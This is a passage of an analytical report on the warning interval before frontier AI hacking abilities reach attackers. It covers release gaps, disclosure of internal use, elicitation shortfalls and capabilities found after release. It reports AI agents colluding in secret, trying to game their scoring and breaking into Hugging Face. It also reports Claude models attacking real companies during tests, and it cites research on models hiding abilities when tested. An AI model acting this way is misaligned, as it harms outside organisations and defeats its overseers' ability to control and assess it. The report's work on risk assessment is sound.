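A long gap also means that outsiders learn about the ability later, unless the company tells them early. Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos Preview for 30 days when the public first heard of it through a data leak. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked draft announcement that described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Without the leak, most defenders would have waited another 12 days for the official announcement.

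Anthropic wrote in April that many of its partners had already been using Mythos for several weeks. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that this early access should have counted as a public deployment, which would have required Anthropic to publish a discussion of the model's risks under its own policy. The definition of release affects the warning interval because, if only general availability counts, a company can give a model to dozens of organisations before it has a duty to inform everyone else.

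Rival developers also keep working during the gap, *g*. Suppose an open-weight developer needs eight months from the end of a closed model's training to match it, and learns nothing from its release. The open-weight lag, *L*, is six months if the closed model comes out after two months, and four months if it comes out after four. The open-weight model becomes available on the same day in both cases, so the delay only moves two months from *L* to *g*. The delay postpones open release only if the rival depends on the closed model, for example to train its own model on the closed model's answers (distillation).

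### What companies disclose about internal use

Outsiders could learn about a dangerous ability earlier if companies reported on models that only their employees use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use. They must also report on those risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a description of how a model has been used and how the developer expects it to be used.

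*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) objects that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers must disclose about internal models or what they must make public. Quarterly reporting is also too slow for most of the recent models in the table. A model that spends six weeks inside a company, as Mythos Preview did, can enter use and reach its first customers between two reports. Quarterly reports would have helped with GPT-4, whose gap covered two full quarters.

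SB 53 has faster deadlines for critical safety incidents. According to Delaney and colleagues, developers normally have 15 days to report one, but only 24 hours when people could soon be killed or badly hurt. Developers can only report the incidents they notice.

An outsider who reads companies' safety policies cannot predict when a company would tell anyone about a dangerous model it had not released. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these policies, and seven got zero for the role they give to internal auditors. Most also use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development.

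Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report whether their internal models are far ahead of their public ones in areas such as hacking. Developers would also publish a few benchmark scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. For Mythos Preview, such a report could have come in late February or March.

Companies have reasons to resist reporting. A report might reveal a new training run long before release, and evidence that a company is shifting computing power to internal use might push its competitors to do the same. Charnock and colleagues respond that companies could give the details to regulators and auditors in confidence and publish a summary later. For governments, this would shorten *d*, the delay before people learn of the ability, but most defenders would still have to wait.

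Outsiders have already done some work of this kind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Charnock and colleagues also mention a METR employee who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Both exercises examined whether companies could control their agents. A browser maker would instead need to know what the unreleased models could do to its software.

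Internal use may become more important. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. One predicted that companies would keep their largest models and sell cheaper ones distilled from them. The sample is small, and these are forecasts. If they are right, tests run shortly before a public release will often measure a weaker model than the one the company has been using.

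### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

So far, the danger has come from people who obtain a model, but in 2026 models also caused harm during testing, before anyone had a result to warn about.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a capability test. In its 21 July disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had reduced the models' safeguards to measure everything they could do. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

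METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the main events. On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone, and some had accidentally received impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, many of them about how to cheat. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, with about 700 of them taking part. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI would score the exercise.

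These numbers are approximate. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR states that the report discloses every removal important to its conclusions.

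Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert about unusual activity followed on 19 July, and on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. If the agents count as the actors of concern and OpenAI as the party that could respond, the warning interval was −9 days.

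OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message that one agent left for others to 12 May, during training. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, that staff traced it to the same kind of activity, and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI's security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and the tests resumed, but the people leading that response did not realise how significant the messages were.

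If OpenAI had acted on the observation in late May, it would have had about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Acting on the alert in June would have given it two weeks. CSIS criticises the company for repairing the immediate weaknesses and carrying on. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In this case, *d* depended more on whether the right people heard what their colleagues had seen than on the quality of a test.

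### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and found three incidents the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

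In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, dates the incident to January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The wider search makes the count more credible, though it too depended on automated scans.

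All four incidents happened during hacking exercises that an outside partner had built and that Anthropic regularly runs before release. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but the partner's systems were connected to the internet by mistake. The models then attacked real targets:

- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.
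- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and took data from it.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository. It was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's systems and stopped when it concluded that they were real.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. By September, it judged instead that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. It also acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe.

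Measured the same way as for OpenAI, the warning interval was about −3 months for the earliest incident in the July report and about −7 months for the one in January. In the incident that AISI reported in August, AISI had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for the test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Criminals still had to wait for a release, a theft or an open-weight model to get these abilities. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, the models used basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. But more time before release does not by itself protect against harm that a model causes on its own, because that risk begins with the first test. Reducing it depends on isolating the tests properly and monitoring them as they run.

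### Estimates for g and d

For the leading models of 2025 and 2026, a reasonable range for *g* is three weeks to three and a half months. The low end is how long METR had with GPT-5, and the high end is the time from the first internal use of Mythos Preview to the release of Fable 5. For the first users outside the company, *g* is most likely one to one and a half months, based on Astra and Mythos Preview. GPT-4's gap of more than six months is no longer a good guide.

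The range for *d* depends on who has to learn of the ability:

| Who learns | *d*, from the end of training | Time left before the first release |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 0 to 1 month | about 1 to 1½ months |
| Outside testers | *g* minus a few weeks at most | a few days to 4 weeks |
| The public | usually equal to *g* | 0 to 1 month |

The company's range is partly inferred because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the exact day training ended. Outside testers get their results only when they finish testing, so a tester with one week of access may learn of an ability just days before release. For the public, the best recent case is Astra, which OpenAI announced 27 days before release. All three rows depend on the company noticing what happens in its tests. In the case from January, that took Anthropic about seven months.

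In the invented example used to introduce the formula, the company learned of the ability two months before release. The documented cases suggest a somewhat shorter lead. Defenders outside the company get at most a month of warning before release, and often none, so most of their warning has to come from the open-weight lag and the time attackers need to start using a model.

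## How much ability is added after a model has been tested

Each month of the elicitation shortfall, *e*, shortens the warning interval by one month. Part of the shortfall exists on the day of the test, because the testers ran out of time or money. The rest builds up afterwards, as people find better ways to use models that are already in circulation.

### How the same model comes to do more

A language model's weights stay the same while people use it. But the weights only determine how the model continues a given text, so its performance also depends on what that text contains and how much the model is allowed to write.

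The prompt is the easiest thing to change. A user can include a few solved examples or ask the model to work step by step. A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing out the intermediate steps lets it use more computation on the problem. It can also refer back to those steps as it continues.

Tools let a model act and see the results. A model with a command line can run a program it has written, read the error message and try again. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave models machine-learning engineering tasks with and without direct access to files and a command line. This access made a far larger difference than anything else they tried.

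A scaffold can also divide up a task or prompt the model to reconsider when it is stuck. Some of the benefit may come from extra computation. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) compared several scaffolds on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 while keeping the model fixed. Ranking the scaffolds by average score gave the same order as ranking them by running cost. This does not prove that the extra spending raised the scores, because an agent that gets further in a puzzle also has more to do.

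Another method is to make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt in twenty succeeds, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success, but someone then has to recognise it. When Brilliantov and colleagues had a model make independent attempts and submit the one it rated highest, the submission ranked almost 7 percentile points below the model's best attempt. Hackers can recognise a success more easily because an exploit either works or doesn't, although failed attempts on a real system may set off alarms.

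Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small amount of data. It used to require specialists, but AI agents can now do some of the work. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gave agents small models that had been through only the first stage of training. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised their average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. But nearly all the models that agents trained did worse than random guessing on a set of hard science questions.

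Developers also keep training models that outsiders have already tested. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version, which completed a cyber range that no model had completed before.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare these methods directly, because one may improve arithmetic and another factual recall. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common measure. They call the methods post-training enhancements and divide them into five types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and producing better data for fine-tuning. For each enhancement they ask how much more training computation would have brought the same improvement. The answer is its compute-equivalent gain, which takes four steps to calculate:

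1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computation *C*.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine. It outperformed GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. Training GPT-3 took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved performance on these questions more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. The fine-tuning added only about 0.1% to Toolformer's original training computation.

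The table shows some of the other estimates. Most are lower bounds, because Davidson and colleagues often knew only that the enhanced model had outperformed a larger one.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | none | 5 to 50 times higher |
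| Working step by step | more than 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times higher |
| An agent scaffold | more than 10 on a programming benchmark | none | about 80 times higher |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions with a trained checker | more than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | about 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | about 10 on a range of benchmarks | about 2.5% | unchanged |

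Most of the enhancements in the review had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Epoch AI's summary under the same title gives a typical range of 5 to 30. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000, and the cheapest fine-tuning in the review, at under 0.01%, would cost less than $5,000. A criminal group could therefore afford to improve a frontier model, even though very few organisations can train one.

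Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers rather than running their own experiments. They have little confidence in any single estimate but consider the overall picture informative. A gain of 5 on one benchmark doesn't make a model as good all round as one trained with five times the computation, because more training usually helps with a much wider range of tasks.

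The gains cannot simply be multiplied either. In one case in the review, fine-tuning on carefully cleaned data produced a gain of more than 67 on mathematics. When the model also generated many answers and submitted the most common one, the gain was more than 2,000. On science and engineering benchmarks, the corresponding gains were about 5 and just over 6. Two enhancements may also overlap, for example if both work mainly by making the model compute for longer. Davidson and colleagues leave open how large the total gain could become.

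Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to forecast how these gains would grow over time. They wanted to know how dangerous a model might become after its developer published its weights or a thief stole them. They estimated growth rates, but called them very rough and warned that many inputs were guesses. Their main conclusion was that the existing data could not support a forecast. They recommended experiments on how enhancements combine, measured with benchmarks for dangerous abilities instead of an ill-defined "average task".

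Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* has since measured the gain from an important new technique, training models to reason at length before answering. It compared OpenAI's o1, which was trained this way, with GPT-4o, its likely predecessor, and found a gain of about 9 on a set of difficult science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. In the Claude models, reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to the gain.

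When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2023, asking a model to work step by step was an optional extra. Developers now train models to do it, so testers get most of that gain without any effort. The 2023 figures therefore indicate how large an overlooked enhancement might be, but somewhat overstate what testers miss now.

### Converting a gain into months

To convert a gain into months, one can work out how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same improvement. If *G* is the compute-equivalent gain and *R* is the factor by which effective training computation grows each year, the shortfall in months is

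**e = 12 × log G / log R**

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold per year since 2020. Better algorithms and data also let developers use that computation more efficiently. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold per year for this improvement, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. Multiplying the two central estimates gives 50-fold annual growth in effective computation. At that rate, a fivefold gain in effective computation equals log 5 / log 50 = 0.41 years of growth, or about 5 months, and a 20-fold gain equals about 9 months.

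Estimates of the efficiency improvement vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several of about threefold to fourfold per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates 16-fold to 60-fold per year. This analysis tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least training computation, so it may apply better to developers who are catching up than to those in the lead. The table shows what each estimate implies.

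| Compute-equivalent gain | Efficiency grows 3× a year (*R* = 15) | 10× a year (*R* = 50) | 60× a year (*R* = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 20 | 13 months | 9 months | 6 months |

Faster progress makes *e* smaller because the next generation of models soon matches whatever ability the testers missed. The logarithm also limits the effect of errors in estimating the gain. If the true gain is 20 and the estimate is 10, the result is usually off by only two or three months.

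Some improvements help more at larger scale. In a comparison described by Epoch AI, the Transformer was about 6 times as efficient as an older type of network in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs that used 30 times more computation. Post-training enhancements may depend on scale in a similar way. Davidson and colleagues note that step-by-step prompting typically helps larger models more, so a gain measured on a small model in 2022 could understate the gain for a large one in 2026.

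### Token budgets in hacking tests

Time horizons offer a second way to estimate *e*, one that does not depend on training computation. The best-documented case comes from a study of hacking by Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, in early 2026. The study used 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten professionals in offensive security helped to calibrate, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the researchers raised the budget of OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million tokens. The model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, a gain equal to about 10 months of progress, or about 8 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months.

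Both figures may somewhat overstate the effect of the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so the model got a second try as well as a larger budget. It would probably have solved some of those tasks on a second try with the original budget. An attacker can also try twice, so this matters less for judging the danger than for explaining the gain. The longest task in the seven benchmarks behind the study takes an expert 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon appears to be an extrapolation.

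An earlier study by one of the researchers suggests how much the method can affect the result. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) reports a horizon of 6 minutes for the best models in June 2025, with a single attempt per task. If that horizon had doubled every five to six months, it would have reached about 15 minutes by early 2026, but the new study found three hours. Different tasks and human timings probably explain part of the difference, and more generous test conditions another part.

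AISI and the security company Irregular found the same effect on their own private tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that larger token budgets rarely helped until late 2025, because models lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Newer models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

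Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. A developer that stopped testing at 2 million tokens might conclude that the model was well below a capability threshold it had already reached.

An attacker can afford the larger budget. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and always less than $60. Testers pay more in total because they have to repeat many tasks many times to get a reliable success rate, whereas an attacker may need only one success.

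Models also do better on longer attacks when they can use more tokens. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on its cyber ranges by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget takes no special skill.

A larger budget helps more on some tasks than on others. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) used completed test runs to calculate how models would have scored with lower spending limits. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, larger budgets improved results, but by very different amounts for different models. On a test of defensive work, they made no meaningful difference. If this were true of defensive work in general, cheap computation would help attackers more than defenders, but a single benchmark is weak evidence for that.

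### Why the shortfall may be smaller

These calculations probably overstate *e* for the best tests, partly because better elicitation improves every model, including the later ones used for comparison. If a new model and last year's model both gain two doublings from a larger budget, the new model's lead is unchanged, and so is the lag between closed and open-weight models. But the older model can still do something its testers did not see, and that ability matters to an attacker regardless of how the model ranks.

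The conversion from doublings to months depends on the growth rate used. Newer models benefit more from large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget understate how fast abilities are growing. If horizons at full budget double every 4 months, the 1.76 doublings in the Lyptus study equal 7 months instead of 10.

Gains also differ greatly between tasks. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language benchmarks. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. AISI, citing results from METR, cautions that larger budgets may not help with every kind of software task. The hacking figures are therefore weak evidence about gains in biology.

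Strong models may also need less scaffolding than they used to. Brilliantov and colleagues compared four elaborate scaffolds with a single agent that had a few basic tools on machine-learning engineering tasks, giving all of them the same time and hardware. The simple agent matched or beat the elaborate scaffolds with every frontier model they tried. Adding helpers to it did not improve the results, and three agents that could send each other messages did worse. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, one elaborate scaffold was ahead on average, but the difference was within the margin of error. These results may not apply fully to hacking, but they suggest that testers with a simple agent and plenty of tokens miss less than they would have in 2023.

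There is some evidence in the other direction. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) reports training models to reproduce, without a scaffold, what other models had done with one. Models of the same size always fell short, but larger models, or models allowed to reason for longer, could narrow or close the gap. So the next generation of models may not need a given scaffold, but someone who has downloaded a current model can still benefit from it.

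Finally, good testers already work hard at elicitation. Developers remove safeguards before they test, and AISI allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports METR's finding that differences in elicitation can matter much more than differences between model versions, so this effort is worthwhile. The effort should bring *e* well below the 10 months in the Lyptus case, because a test that starts with 50 million tokens already finds most of what the larger budget revealed in that case.

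Defenders who rely on academic papers get much weaker evidence. Gringras and Salahshoor audited papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and science. The typical paper tested a model that scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time on an index of overall ability. At the current pace of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. Among papers that stated when they ran the tests, the typical gap was 3.5 points, or three months. The lag comes mainly from the choice of model, and poor elicitation adds to it. Only about a fifth of the full articles on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was switched on.

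### Scaffolds and the gap between open and closed models

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that restricting access to individual models achieves less than governments hope, because an attacker with a good scaffold may not need the best model. It cites AgentFlow, which searches automatically for better scaffolds, as evidence that much of the result with an open-weight model can come from the scaffold. If so, attackers who download such models could catch up with a closed model that testers had examined in a simple set-up.

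The paper also considers the objection that good scaffolds take expertise to build. In its experiments, an assisted set-up found all nine flaws, but only after people who knew the field had spent months designing it. Working autonomously, it found none. On this view, a typical attacker without a frontier model is still a long way from a usable ability. The paper replies that state-linked groups and organised criminals already have the skills, and that anyone can use a scaffold once it has been published. This is convincing for those groups, but amateurs are still delayed until someone publishes a working scaffold.

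The gap between open-weight and closed models need not narrow if closed models get the same treatment. The newest models gain the most from large token budgets, and these have usually been closed. In *PostTrainBench*, the open-weight models GLM-4.7, MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking did little or nothing to improve the small models they were supposed to train, even though they used a scaffold that worked as well for Claude Opus 4.5 as Anthropic's own. Scaffolds therefore bring open-weight models closer to what closed models showed in tests, but not necessarily to what closed models can do. The formula already includes this effect in *e*, so shortening the open-weight lag, *L*, for the same reason would count it twice.

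### Models that recognise tests

The estimates so far assume that a model tries its best in a test. But *Exploration Hacking* (2026) warns that a model that recognises a test of its dangerous abilities might hide them to avoid further safeguards or a decision not to release it. More computation would not necessarily reveal a hidden ability. Fine-tuning may work better. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers trained models to hide an ability, and a small amount of further training often recovered it. Nobody knows how well this would work on a model that hides abilities of its own accord. The effect of deliberate underperformance therefore can't be estimated in months, and any range for *e* leaves it out.

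### A range for e

For hacking tests with a modest token budget and a simple scaffold, *e* is probably 5 to 10 months. The Lyptus study gives 7 to 10 months, depending on the doubling time. Gains of 5 to 20 times in training computation correspond to 5 to 9 months at Epoch AI's central growth rates.

A reasonable guess for the most careful tests is 2 to 5 months. This assumes that testers with large budgets and no safeguards in their way already find about half of the gain, measured on the logarithmic scale, but no study has measured that share directly. The first worked example uses an invented value of 4 months, which is within this range. There is no comparable measurement for biology. The shortfall may be similar for written advice, but a better set-up adds little when the obstacle is practical laboratory skill.

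The two ranges differ enough to change whether there is any warning. With AISI's open-weight lag of four to seven months and an *e* of three months, attackers would wait one to four months after a closed model's release for a good enough downloadable model. If *e* is ten months, such a model was available before the closed one came out.

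## Abilities discovered after release: documented cases

People usually discover a missed ability by trying an existing model in a new way and getting much better results than earlier tests produced.

Some abilities discovered after release were in the model all along, but nobody had used the right prompt, allowed enough attempts or provided basic tools such as a command line. Testers could have found these abilities before release by trying harder, and once somebody publishes the right prompt, anyone can use them. Other abilities come partly from new software, such as a scaffold with a debugger or a team of agents with separate jobs. Even careful testers could miss these, because the software may not have existed at the time of the test, but attackers have to build or obtain that software before they can use them.

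The delay before a discovery is calendar time, so it differs from the elicitation shortfall, *e*. Researchers might need only a week with a new model to find an ability that ordinary progress would have taken a year to produce.

### Better prompts for GPT-3 and GPT-4o

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. Over the next two years, researchers found that even very large language models struggled with problems that take several steps. In May 2022, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" before the answer made models much more accurate on such problems. On MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, the original GPT-3's accuracy rose from 3.3% to 19.0%, and that of a newer version, text-davinci-002, rose from 17.7% to 78.7%.

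These scores also give an estimate of *e*. With the extra phrase, the 2020 model did about as well as the newer version without it. The two models are nearly two years apart, so the shortfall on this test was nearly two years of progress. This estimate applies only to arithmetic of this sort, and to a period when few people had studied prompting.

The ability may have gone unnoticed for less than two years. Kojima and colleagues acknowledge that Reynolds and McDonell had demonstrated a similar prompt on a simple arithmetic problem in 2021, though without measuring its effect across different tasks.

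Some of the reported gains also came from a weak baseline. On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, the phrase seemed to raise text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8%. But the model scored 54.3% without the phrase when the researchers changed how they asked for the final answer. The same change had little effect on MultiArith, where the model still scored only 22.7% without the phrase, so the improvement in arithmetic was real.

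Hacking tests have produced similar discoveries. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag exercises at high-school level. Its creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40. In March 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of the 81 exercises they used, and took this as a sign of weak hacking ability. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (December 2024), Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reported solving 81 of 85, or 95%.

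The 29% and 95% results come from different models, because the Palisade agent used GPT-4o to act and the stronger o1-preview to plan. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o solved 50% of the usable exercises within ten attempts using the benchmark's original set-up. GPT-4o solved 92% within five attempts using a better set-up in which it did its own planning.

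Having the model write down a thought before each command helped most. The team also gave it more turns and a fuller record of what it had already tried. Extra hacking tools helped much less. Without them, the team's best agent solved 78 exercises instead of 81. GPT-4o therefore already had most of this ability, and a small team needed only weeks to bring it out.

Turtayev and colleagues worried that some answers had been in the training data, so they told an agent to submit answers without doing the exercises. It got nine right. Leaving out those nine would not lower GPT-4o's 92%, and any memorised answers were available to the weaker set-up too, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. The researchers did not retest Gemini 1.0, so their study does not show how much the Google DeepMind test missed.

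### Exploiting vulnerabilities that are already public

Early tests of hacking agents mostly used practice exercises. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu et al., April 2024) tested ten models on 15 real vulnerabilities, most of them in open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) within five attempts, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. The other nine models exploited none.

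The agent was 91 lines of code and gave GPT-4 ordinary tools, including a terminal and a web browser. The ability was therefore mainly one that had gone unnoticed. According to the paper, the model's training data ran to November 2023, so this version of GPT-4 had been available for five months at most.

However, the researchers gave GPT-4 the published description of each vulnerability. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one of the 15 (7%). It identified the correct vulnerability in a third of cases but could rarely exploit it. The agent could also search the web, where it may have found further help.

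Whether the descriptions make the test unrealistic depends on the attack. Anyone can read them, and many organisations are slow to install the corresponding fixes, so the 87% is relevant to organisations that update late. The 7% is a better guide for attackers looking for unpublished flaws.

A case from 2026 also began with a published flaw. On 26 March, the developers of the operating system FreeBSD published an advisory about a serious vulnerability that an Anthropic researcher had found with Claude. Three days later, the security company Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for it. Claude wrote one that gave full control of the machine, according to Calif's *MAD Bugs*. The work took about eight hours, and the person in charge was away for much of that time.

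flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic, identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6. If this is right, the exploit came just over seven weeks after the model's release. The same post describes Anthropic's own research from February, which reported more than 500 serious vulnerabilities that AI had found in open-source software. That research was about finding flaws, whereas Calif's exercise was about exploiting one. It is debatable whether this counts as a late discovery, because Calif compares its result with no earlier failure on the same task.

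### Abilities that came from new software

In April 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting errors in how programs handle memory. The best models did poorly, and Meta's researchers concluded that existing AI was unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. In June, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, reported much higher scores.

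They thought Meta's set-up made the tests unrealistically hard because it gave the model a whole program and required an answer straight away, with no written reasoning. Their own scaffold, Naptime, let the model reason, browse the code, run scripts and inspect the program with a debugger. It also checked automatically whether an attack had worked.

GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI had introduced in November 2023, improved from 0.05 to a perfect 1.00 on the simpler tests. Glazunov and Brand reported an improvement from 0.24 to 0.76 on the harder ones, but this overstates the change. The 0.24 was the best published score of any model, while GPT-4 Turbo itself had scored 0.16. Many of the harder problems also contained an unintended shortcut, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 with the shortcut removed.

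The table separates the effect of the scaffold from that of extra attempts. For the harder tests, it uses the corrected problems and more reliable crash detection.

| GPT-4 Turbo's set-up | Simpler tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

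On the simpler tests, a single attempt with the Naptime scaffold was far better than 20 attempts without it. On the harder tests, the model needed both Naptime and the extra attempts to improve much. Naptime added both tools and room to reason, so part of the gain may have come from an ability that had gone unnoticed.

Naptime took far more effort than a new prompt, because specialists had been working on it since mid-2023. It also required a capable model. On the simpler tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score in 20 attempts rose only from 0.19 with the original prompt to 0.21 with Naptime.

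Glazunov and Brand still thought that AI needed substantial progress before it could matter in a security researcher's daily work. By November 2024, a successor system built around Gemini 1.5 Pro had found an unreported vulnerability in SQLite, a widely used database. Developers were able to fix it before the affected version came out, according to Willison in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. The June tests had included Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Google may have updated the model in between.

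A different kind of scaffold divides the work among several agents. In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, first published in June 2024, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues tested a January version of GPT-4 on 14 web vulnerabilities without giving it descriptions of them. One agent explored the website and made a plan. Another passed tasks to six agents, most of which specialised in one type of attack and had documents about it that the researchers had selected.

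Within five attempts, the team of agents exploited 42% of the vulnerabilities, twice as many as a single agent. The set was small, so this was about six vulnerabilities rather than three. Comparing the 42% with the 7% from April would be misleading because the two studies used different vulnerabilities.

When Zhu and colleagues removed the planning structure and called the specialised agents at random, success within five attempts fell to a sixth, so the structure supplied much, but not all, of the ability. Two open-weight models exploited nothing with the same scaffold. One, Llama 3.1, refused in 31% of cases, so its score partly reflects safeguards that an attacker might remove.

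In 2025, attackers used a scaffold to extend what a released model could do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

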